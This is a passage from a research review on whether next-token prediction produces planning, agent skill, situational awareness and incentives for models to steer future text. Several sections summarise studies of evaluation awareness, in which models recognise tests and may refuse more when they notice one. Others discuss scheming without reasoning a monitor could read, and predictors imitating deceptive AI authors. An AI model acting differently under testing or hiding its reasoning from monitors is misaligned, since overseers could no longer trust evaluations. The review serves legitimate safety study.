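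Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, therefore studied the internals of a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a transformer with a search over moves. They used only the transformer, which reads a position once and gives a probability to each legal move. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the transformer solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. To see why the sacrifice is good, a player has to look ahead to the third move.

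The transformer has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and Jenner and colleagues replaced them one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing those at the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among squares not directly involved, the largest effect in each puzzle was on average only enough to lower it from 50% to 37%. A probe predicted the best third move from the activations with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represented a future move and used it to choose the current one, which is internal planning in the sense used here.

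The experiment used puzzles chosen because look-ahead seemed especially likely in them, so the results show that the network can look ahead, not that it usually does. The network, Leela, also learned differently from a language model. It builds on AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and took its training targets from a search. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead in a single pass, but not that predicting human games would teach it to.

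In later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned priors that override look-ahead. A network that contains a planning mechanism may therefore fail to act on the plan.

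Some game-playing networks learned only by predicting recorded play. Ma and Rui cite earlier work on the board game Othello, in which transformers trained on move sequences developed an internal representation of the board. Researchers could change the network's predictions by altering this representation. A representation of the current board is useful for planning, but a network can also use it just to tell which moves are legal.

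*Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models on players' games and found that the models could outperform those players with low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often. Suppose players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and spread their mistakes over many other moves. A perfect predictor of their play gives the best move a probability of 60%. With ordinary sampling it plays as well as the players do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time. The paper attributes the models' advantage to this removal of scattered errors and presents no evidence of new abstract reasoning. A predictor can therefore surpass the people it learned from without looking further ahead than they did.

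### From a planned line to a standing goal

In these experiments, the context determines what the network plans for. The first line of a couplet sets the rhyme sound, a question sets the noun, and a chess position sets the side to play for. None of these studies varied the context to look for a goal that persists across contexts.

The studies also found no general planner that a single goal could direct. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as piecemeal. Their models used one mechanism for choosing "an" and another for rhymes, and even the largest did poorly at choosing "la" over "el" before Spanish nouns. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying rhymes contributed little to answering questions. But the open language models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and larger ones might have more general mechanisms.

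The plans also cover only a short stretch of text. A second line of verse ends about eight tokens after the line break, and the plan has no use after that.

Planning could still make a standing goal more dangerous if a model acquired one in some other way. Hanna and Ameisen note that such a model might scheme without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read, though they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3. Their method starts from one word in the output and traces what caused it, but a hidden goal might never show up in any single word. They suggest tracing broader actions instead, such as refusing a request or recommending a product. Researchers would first have to find an activation pattern that corresponds to the action and show that it affects the model's behavior.

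## Whether lower loss makes models better at agent tasks

In an agent task, a model gets an aim and some tools, then repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Doing this well is a form of prompted agency, which writers on both sides of the dispute expect to grow as loss falls. How closely agency follows loss is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether anyone could use a loss curve to predict when models will become capable agents.

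For years, researchers could only study the link between loss and agent performance indirectly. Base models often fail to follow the formats that agent software requires, so most studies instead compare loss with scores on exam questions, word problems and reading tests.

### Equal loss and sudden abilities

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models shared the same design, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese training text. When the team plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one with the same loss that was trained briefly. On a set of trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and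 score was −0.996.

On four other benchmarks, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models began to do better than guessing only when their loss fell to about 2.2. The 28 smaller models that the team trained on at most 500 billion tokens stayed close to guessing on all four. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. But if skill at agent tasks appears in the same way, it may not be predictable from the scores of weaker models.

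Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that such jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. As the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%, so the score seems to jump even though the skill improves evenly. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's team replotted earlier results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they acknowledged that some jumps could be real.

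Du and colleagues tested this explanation on the exam questions. The probability that a model gave to the correct option is a continuous measure, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. It adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that is certain of a random choice averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

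Chance also contributes to apparent jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so the scoring rule alone didn't create the gap. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Sheng Lu and colleagues explain supposedly emergent abilities as a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and what a model picks up from examples in its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests trusting a claimed jump more if it persists when the metric and prompt change, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

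Success rates on agent tasks are especially prone to jumps caused by scoring, because these tasks usually take many steps and are scored only as solved or unsolved. If a task takes 30 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 21% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 74%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their success rate rises less steeply with per-step accuracy. Still, a sudden rise in success on long tasks doesn't have to mean that something new has appeared inside the network.

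### How far the relationship extends

By 2025 several groups had fitted formulas that predict benchmark scores from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the data behind one well-known set of these formulas and found that only 18 of its 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores worsened as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped late, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

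Loss may still matter for the other 61%, because a late jump is still an improvement. The finding is about whether we can extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. Results also depend on how researchers measure them. On one reading task, which of two sets of web text seemed to produce better models depended on whether the researchers computed loss on web text or code. One research group got an irregular curve on commonsense questions, while another got a clean one with a different number of answer choices and other differences in set-up.

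Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the cause of such differences in more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training text substantially shifted the relationship between the two losses, while changing the model's size, optimizer settings or basic architecture made little difference. One of their models never beat guessing on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers kept falling along the predicted curve. A model can therefore make steady progress toward an ability before its accuracy improves.

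Building on this result, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) hold in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with equal loss have similar abilities as long as the training data stay the same, but that this no longer holds when the data change. This is compatible with the 39% figure, because two models with the same loss can be equally capable even if nobody could have predicted their abilities from higher losses. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested only very small models on a few easy tasks, so for larger models the claim depends mainly on the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

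When two models are trained on the same data, equal loss is good evidence that they have similar ability, but doesn't guarantee it. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimizer that favours updates helpful to many parts of the training text at once. On three different mixtures of data, 3-billion-parameter models trained with it reached the same pretraining loss as models trained with a standard optimizer, but did better on later benchmarks.

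Part of the trouble is that average loss gives every token equal weight. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by learning a weight for each token in a sample of 550 texts, so that a model's weighted loss would predict its benchmark scores. They fitted the weights on smaller open models and tested them on larger ones. The weighted loss predicted scores better than the plain average on five of six benchmarks. The typical error fell from about 15 percentage points to 4 on exam questions, and from 27 to 8 on mathematical word problems. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the highly weighted tokens were ones that a model could get right only by tracking who held which ball.

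This suggests that losses on individual tokens contain much of the information lost in the average. But fitting the weights requires already knowing the benchmark scores of many models, and none of the six benchmarks was an agent task.

### Running base models as agents

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ASAP, a method for measuring agency in base models directly. ASAP presents a task as a log for the model to continue. The model writes some reasoning and a command, then a program runs the command and adds the output to the log. This repeats for up to 30 steps, and the model's parameters never change.

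Each log opens with three steps that a post-trained model took on the same task, such as listing the files in a project. The researchers checked that these steps did not reveal the solution. The program gives the model one hint if it tries to finish without editing anything, and another if it keeps repeating a command.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects in which the model must change the code to pass the benchmark's tests. Six open base models solved between 7% and 38% of the problems on a single attempt. The better base models often succeed on such long runs, though low loss on fixed text doesn't guarantee it. Size explains little of the spread, as two Qwen models a generation apart, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, solved 7% and 34%.

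Qin and colleagues also tracked one of their own models, with 30 billion parameters, through five stages of pretraining. It solved 10.15% of the problems after the first two stages, a general one and one that added questions, answers and instructions. The third stage introduced agent trajectories and lengthened the context from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The model's success rate rose to 22.95% two-thirds of the way through that stage and 27.30% by its end. It reached 30.65% after two more stages with more trajectories and longer contexts.

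General pretraining helped too, though less. Over the last third of the first stage, success on agent tasks rose by 2.23 percentage points, while the average score on conventional benchmarks rose by only 0.25. This is the study's best evidence that ordinary text prediction improves performance on agent tasks, since developers had not yet added any trajectories to the training data. Over the last third of the second stage, agent success rose by only 0.73 points, while the conventional benchmark average rose by 2.31.

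During the second stage, the model mostly learned to keep to the format. In the logs, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of runs produced a usable change to the code. After the third stage, 64% did. The model also edited source files without a hint more often (in 43% of runs), ran tests more often (in 66%), and got stuck in repeated commands much less often.

The third stage still used next-token prediction, but on different text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same on a larger scale, using the usual next-token loss to train a base model on about 300 billion tokens of synthetic agent data and related text before any post-training. Learning to predict records of agents at work can evidently produce a good deal of agency, which fits the simulator view. A rise in agency may therefore reflect what developers put in the training text more than how low the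 average loss has become.

Qin and colleagues tracked training stages rather than loss, so their results don't show how much a given fall in loss improves agency. Training also added the trajectories and the longer context at the same time. The model from the second stage had to read logs longer than any it had trained on, using a method for stretching its context, so part of the later gain may come from reading long logs better. Removing the opening steps also lowered success on a sample of 100 problems, from 42% to 28% for one base model and from 33% to 24% for another.

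### What post-training adds

Qin and colleagues also compared two base models with their post-trained versions on the same 500 problems.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
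| Explicitly submitted a solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Produced no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models already test their work in most runs, but they are much worse at trying again after a failure and at finishing. Teacher forcing may be one reason, because it gives a model little practice recovering from its own mistakes. However, the base models ran with ASAP's opening steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the standard agent software, so the differences don't measure the effect of post-training alone.

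The bug report supplies the goal here, even though the model's persistence after a failed test looks like its own commitment to one. The comparison shows that post-training makes models more reliable at pursuing goals given in a prompt, but it doesn't test whether they have standing goals.

Base models also solve more problems when they get several attempts. The Qwen base model solved 56% of the problems at least once in eight tries, more than its post-trained version solved in one. The base model may therefore already be capable of much of what post-training brings out. The eight-attempt figure is little evidence of how consistently models succeed or fail, which is different from how often they succeed.

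### Predicting the finished agent

If base models already contain much of the ability, measurements taken before post-training should help predict how good the finished agent will be. Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light post-training, on 70,000 examples, and their ranking did not change. But the gap between the weaker and stronger models narrowed, because the two weakest each gained about 12 percentage points and the two strongest about 3. A poor score before post-training can therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task's format.

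*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed predictor for small models that run on phones. The researchers took a checkpoint every 50,000 training steps, gave each one the same post-training, and measured how well it then used software tools. They fitted a simple regression to predict this result from the checkpoint's scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and its *sampling lift*, which is how much more often it solves a problem with 16 attempts than with one. A checkpoint that solves 20% of problems on one attempt and 45% within 16 has a lift of 25 points. The lift matters because post-training can teach a model to choose solutions it already produces occasionally.

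They fitted the regression to checkpoints from before step 500,000, and its predictions tracked the measured results for later checkpoints. Programming benchmark scores had the largest weight, 38%, perhaps because writing code resembles calling tools. The average benchmark score could keep rising after performance following post-training had stopped improving, so anyone relying on that average would have wrongly expected further pretraining to produce better agents.

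One of their post-training experiments shows that a model can reason well and still fail at agent tasks. When this training used only long reasoning problems, the model solved 91% of a set of competition mathematics problems but none of SWE-bench Verified. Adding records of agents at work taught the model to act through tools, which raised its SWE-bench score to 27% and left its mathematics score at 91%.

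The predictor doesn't use loss, and Zhao and colleagues pretrained their model by distillation, in which a network learns to match a larger network's probabilities instead of the actual next token. Their results therefore support forecasting from base models in general, but they don't connect agency to next-token loss. Some developers do forecast from loss, which they measure on text similar to what the model will work with. Qin and colleagues report that the developers of Composer 2, a coding model, chose between base models by their loss on whole codebases, and that others have tried loss on agent trajectories.

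### Whether predicting consequences helps a model act

A model that learns to predict what follows an action might use that knowledge to choose better actions. This is one of the main reasons to expect agency from prediction. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, in a text game about household tasks such as heating an apple and throwing it away.

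Developers sometimes give such models extra reinforcement learning that rewards them for predicting what the game will show after an action. Che and colleagues rewarded one model for matching what happened, a second for matching a result from an unrelated moment in the game, and a third according to a coin flip. They then measured how often each model predicted correctly and how many tasks it solved when it could choose from a list of allowed actions.

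| Reward during extra training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Matching the real result | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Matching an unrelated result | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on unrelated results became much worse at prediction than before training, yet it solved three times as many tasks on a single attempt. Training on real results brought only a small further gain. When the researchers removed the list of actions, the model trained on real results solved 53% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 71% for the model trained on unrelated results and 74% for the one trained on coin flips.

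The extra training seems to have changed how the models used what they already knew. All three compared possible actions more often before choosing, and they spent only 2% to 3% of their steps in loops, down from 25%. The model rewarded by coin flips can't have improved by learning more about the game, because coin flips contain no information about apples or microwaves.

Che and colleagues cite a contrary result. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues trained a model to predict the states of a Rubik's cube. This made the model's internal representation of the cube more accurate, and greater accuracy was associated with larger gains from later reinforcement learning. The results may differ because one mistake about a cube's state can ruin a whole solution, while a household game lets the player look around and try again.

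The experiment suggests that predicting consequences better doesn't necessarily make a model a better agent. But it doesn't show that prediction in pretraining is useless for agency, because every model in it started with the knowledge of a network already trained on an enormous amount of text. To test pretraining in the same way, researchers could train base models on agent logs with the results shuffled between commands, then see whether those models act less competently than ones trained on the true logs.

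## Situational awareness and the incentive to influence the text

A corpus that teaches a model to act like an agent also contains a great deal of writing about AI systems, so a predictor can learn a lot about systems like itself. It may not connect those facts to itself, and even if it does, it may have no incentive to use them. A network could represent exactly what it is and still only predict text. Conversely, a forecasting system with no representation of itself might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them.

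### Facts about models and facts about oneself

Web text includes research papers on language models, company announcements, software documentation and arguments about whether chatbots can think. Knowledge of these things lowers next-token loss, just as knowledge of medieval history does. If an article begins "ChatGPT is a chatbot developed by", a network that raises its probability for the right name from 50% to 95% lowers its loss there by 0.64 nats.

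For situational awareness, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, require a model's knowledge of such facts to be *self-locating*, meaning that the model connects the facts to itself. They imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt needs daily medication, he won't look for it until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt.

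Pretraining gives little direct reward for making that connection. The word "I" in a training document refers to whoever wrote it, which is never the network in training, even when the writer is a language model. Suppose an older chatbot explains in a transcript that its knowledge ends in 2021, and the network training on it has seen text from 2025. The network should predict "2021", and it would do worse if it mistook the chatbot for itself.

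Berglund and colleagues think self-locating knowledge could emerge in pretraining because it would make a model's detailed internal picture of the world more accurate, but they leave open whether it would also improve prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that even deployed models lack self-knowledge. It points out that nothing in their training selects for accurate self-models, although fine-tuning might produce one.

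*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sampled about 90,000 continuations from small open models at many stages of training and counted those written in the first person as an AI and those that mentioned an AI in the third person. In the base version of OLMo 2, there was about one first-person case for every 15 third-person ones, and 74% of the first-person cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. After post-training, first-person cases outnumbered third-person ones by almost two to one.

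The training text helps explain the change. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the instruction-tuning examples. Even after this tuning, the model did not consistently treat itself as an AI. When Šekrst asked the finished assistant to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

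### Acting on facts learned in training

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can act on facts they have met only in training, a simpler ability that situational awareness seems to require. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training documents gave no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked how Pangolin would reply to an English question, without mentioning German, and checked which language the model used.

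After training on many copies of the same descriptions, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got at most 6% of answers right across the seven chatbots. The untuned model got 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% with 300 different paraphrases of each description. Important facts also tend to appear in many wordings in a real corpus. Larger models did better in both families tested. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but smaller models were worse at acting on them. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, the model had to combine facts from separate documents, and the best model got 9% right.

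The prompt told the model which chatbot to play, so it had to turn a description into behaviour but didn't have to recognize itself. The fine-tuning sets were also small and artificial, and the models already knew how to do most of the tasks. Berglund and colleagues present the result as a way to forecast situational awareness, and stress that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had a dangerous form of it.

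Another of their experiments shows that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use until training rewards using it. They trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and an answer in German earned 10 more. The prompt didn't mention this bonus. Models that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Control models, which had read the same documents except the ones about Pangolin, never discovered the bonus. The documents alone gave neither group an incentive to earn points, but they determined which behaviour the models found once training rewarded points.

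### Base models and chat models

The most widely used test of situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Its more than 13,000 questions test, among other things, whether a model knows what kind of system it is, can predict its own behaviour, and can tell a test from ordinary use. According to *As a Language Model* (2026), base models score above chance and instruction-tuned models score noticeably higher. Laine and colleagues found that chat models did not have the same advantage over base models on tests of general knowledge, so the gain from post-training seems fairly specific to situational awareness.

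*As a Language Model* also compares base and instruction-tuned models and concludes that post-training strengthens existing self-knowledge instead of creating it. Much of the effect depends on the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Adding the template makes a model describe itself as an AI, and the researchers produced the same self-description without it by altering the model's activations. These results fit the account in which post-training ties self-description to the Assistant character, but they don't show how much the network knows when that character is absent.

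High scores on the dataset may come partly from general ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that these scores correlate moderately with scores on a standard knowledge test. The review calls the overall evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model may identify a public benchmark because it remembers it, or describe itself correctly by repeating a learned template. Models failed the situational awareness tasks in a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, whose methods the review rates as notably strong.

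### Recognizing tests

Researchers have studied one part of situational awareness, recognizing tests, in much more detail, because safety tests are less informative if models behave differently during them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Their best probe ranked a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used only prompt length or special characters reached about 60%, so such surface features don't explain the whole result.

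Researchers disagree about how this ability changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law across 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers excluded the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend and which they suspected had been trained on benchmarks. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) put the Qwen models back in, checked for memorization of the benchmark, and found no sign of it. The table gives Manek's scores for the two model families with the most sizes.

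| Model family | Parameters | Probe score | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Larger models in a family predict text better, but both measures fell with size in Gemma 2, and neither rose steadily in Qwen 2.5. A falling loss therefore does not imply a smooth trend in test recognition. However, these differences are small, come from one set of 400 prompts, and provide little evidence about the largest current models.

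The evidence on training stages is more consistent, partly because two groups studied the same model family, OLMo 3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could already separate benchmark prompts from real user conversations in the base models. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen responses, and stayed about the same afterwards.

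Pretraining could plausibly teach a model to recognize tests without any self-knowledge. Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in subject and style, and a model that identifies the kind of document it is reading will predict the rest better. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned an evaluator or a user, so the probe is less likely to be detecting a mere difference in style. Even so, a model could recognize that a document is a test without concluding that it is itself being tested.

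Models seldom put the distinction into words. The 32-billion-parameter base model gave some sign of suspecting a test in 0.9% of its responses, compared with 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% for the final reasoning model. The base model answered without writing out its reasoning, so it had less opportunity to mention a test. On individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would mention one.

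*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) examined only written reasoning, using 444 safety prompts. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning that followed the required format mentioned a possible test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate sharply. Its training data included responses written by another model to a large set of safety prompts, and 21% of those responses mentioned that the prompt might be a test. This suggests that the next-token loss taught the model to voice suspicion by imitating these examples.

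The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Even the better ones mentioned tests only 8% of the time, and the model's own rate of mentioning them dropped. That rate rose again by about half during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI saw a larger increase in its o3 model. The share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned being tested grew from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Imitating example responses doesn't explain that rise. One possible explanation is that such training rewards models for working out what earns reward.

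It is less clear how much this recognition affects behaviour. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite earlier work in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their responses mentioned a test. But a prompt that looks like a test may be one that models would refuse anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same question, the difference varied widely over training. It tended to grow during reinforcement learning and showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning.

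### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that knows its situation still needs a reason to exploit it. For a predictor, the most natural reason would be that influencing the world makes its predictions more accurate. Abram Demski explored this in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a company whose machine is built only to make accurate predictions. The company's employees come to worry that the machine could improve its accuracy by making self-fulfilling predictions.

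Suppose a service publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it is 50% or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%. Two forecasts, 20% and 98%, would therefore be correct once published. The expected loss of a correct forecast is the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.50 nats for the 20% forecast and 0.10 nats for the 98% forecast. A forecaster that chose its forecast to minimize its loss would announce 98%, because the outcome is easier to predict when depositors panic, and the bank would almost certainly fail as a result.

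Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, and *performatively stable* if it is calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on it. Both forecasts in the example are stable. The paper also gives conditions under which repeatedly retraining on new data leads to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. These conditions require predictions to have only a small effect on the data. The conditions fail at 50%, where a tiny change in the forecast sets off a panic, so a stable forecast can be far from the most accurate one.

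Retraining on past cases would not move the forecaster from 20% to 98%. If it has been publishing 20%, the records show that 20% of such banks failed, so the gradient is zero. If it drifts up to 25%, the next records still show 20%, and training pushes it back. Changing the forecaster's parameters affects its loss both by changing how well it fits known outcomes and by altering the outcomes, but gradient descent on recorded data accounts only for the fit.

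Other kinds of training can also reward a model for influencing outcomes. If the company ran several versions of the service for different banks and each year kept the one with the lowest loss, a version that happened to announce 98% would win. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated a similar effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They showed that adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns, can reveal an incentive to cause such shifts that ordinary training leaves hidden. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their performance by causing such shifts. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, also failed some of their tests, and both kinds of system passed once the researchers applied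 a countermeasure.

A language model could gain from influencing text only if its predictions reached the world before the target text was written, the resulting text was then used to train the model, and training favoured the parameters that caused the change. None of these conditions holds in a single pretraining run on a fixed corpus, because the network's predictions never affect its later inputs, as janus stressed.

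### When models write the next corpus

Chatbots can influence the training data of later models, because people post chatbot text and developers collect it. Some alignment writers argue that this creates a feedback loop between a model and its future inputs, and that the loop tightens as models gain web access and developers retrain them more often. Suppose a chatbot finds a good way to explain a formula. Its users repeat the explanation in articles, which enter the next training corpus and reinforce whatever computation produces that explanation. On this view, training would gradually favour computations that change the world's text in ways that reinforce them, even if no model had any goals.

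Simply mixing model-written text into the corpus doesn't have this effect. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model that always learns its training distribution perfectly. If a fraction λ of the next corpus comes from the current model and the rest from people, then in any given context

new prediction = (1 − λ) × human distribution + λ × current prediction.

Each round therefore multiplies the model's deviation from human text by λ. Suppose people use a certain word 40% of the time in some context and the model gives it 60%. If 30% of each new corpus is model-written (λ = 0.3), the excess shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, then to 1.8. If 90% is model-written, the excess still disappears, but more slowly. If the corpus contains only the model's own text, the excess stays at 20 points. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, describes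 a more limited result for generative models, in which retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

On this model, a predictor gains nothing by steering the text, because later training on human writing undoes the effect. But Hardt assumes that the model-written part of the corpus is a faithful sample of what the model would write. In practice, people choose which outputs to post. Suppose a model gives two explanations equally often, and people repost one of them three times as often as the other. If the next corpus contained only these reposts, the popular explanation would make up 75% of it, then 90% and 96% in the next two rounds. If half of each corpus were fresh human text that used both explanations equally, the popular explanation's share would level off at about 68%.

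Reader selection therefore supplies part of the incentive to influence text that pretraining otherwise lacks, because text that spreads becomes more common in later training data. However, this selection acts across many models and years, and within each run the loss still penalizes any departure from the corpus. It favours text that people like to repeat, and a network can produce such text without representing how that text affects readers. To develop a preference about the world's future text, the network would have to generalize in some further way that the loop doesn't directly reward.

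### Predicting what an AI would write

Model-written text can also affect a predictor's output when the predictor has no influence on that text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) asks how people could safely use a very capable predictor, assuming that pretraining produces one. A user might prompt it with the title page of a brilliant research paper from a future year, hoping it will predict the rest. But if AI systems write much of the best research by then, the author is most likely an AI, and the predictor should predict what that AI would write.

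Suppose a predictor initially gives a 10% probability to an AI author, and AI authors are 20 times as likely as human ones to produce a first page as good as the one in the prompt. After reading the page, the predictor should put the probability of an AI author at 69%. If it also expects future AIs to be deceptive, its continuation may be deceptive too. The paper raises the concern that asking for more impressive work strengthens the inference that the author is an AI. It considers ways to write prompts that make a human author more likely, and it treats self-fulfilling predictions as a separate danger.

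The deception in this scenario is prompted agency, since it belongs to the author that the predictor infers. A sophisticated predictor could use knowledge about AI systems here, including systems much like itself, but even a predictor that identified the author perfectly would not need to conclude that it was that author.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes designing a predictor to be non-agentic rather than hoping that training on human text will make it so. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system trained to imitate people will also imitate their pursuit of goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would instead try to explain why somebody wrote a given sentence. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with each keeping track of its uncertainty. The system could also check the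 proposed actions of AI agents.

This would address the problem of inferring an untrustworthy author more directly than careful prompting does, because the system would give its own estimate of what is true instead of continuing a document. But a published forecast could still change events, so an honest system asked about the bank would still have two correct answers. Developers who kept only the versions with the best record on published forecasts could reintroduce an incentive to pick the alarming answer. Scoring the system only on forecasts that nobody had seen would remove that incentive.

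### How models read their own text

Once a model generates text, its outputs become its inputs, and it could benefit from detecting this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models process their own writing differently from other text. They gave models answers to 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work, and measured the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is low when the model is confident.

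Five post-trained models from different developers each read answers by all five, and every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. This rules out the explanation that one model's answers were easier for every model to predict. According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text, but some of the texts compared differ in more than authorship. For instance, the post-trained Llama 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. Comparing answers to the same questions is more informative. In that comparison, the reduction in entropy on a model's own answers grew steadily with model size, from about zero at around 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

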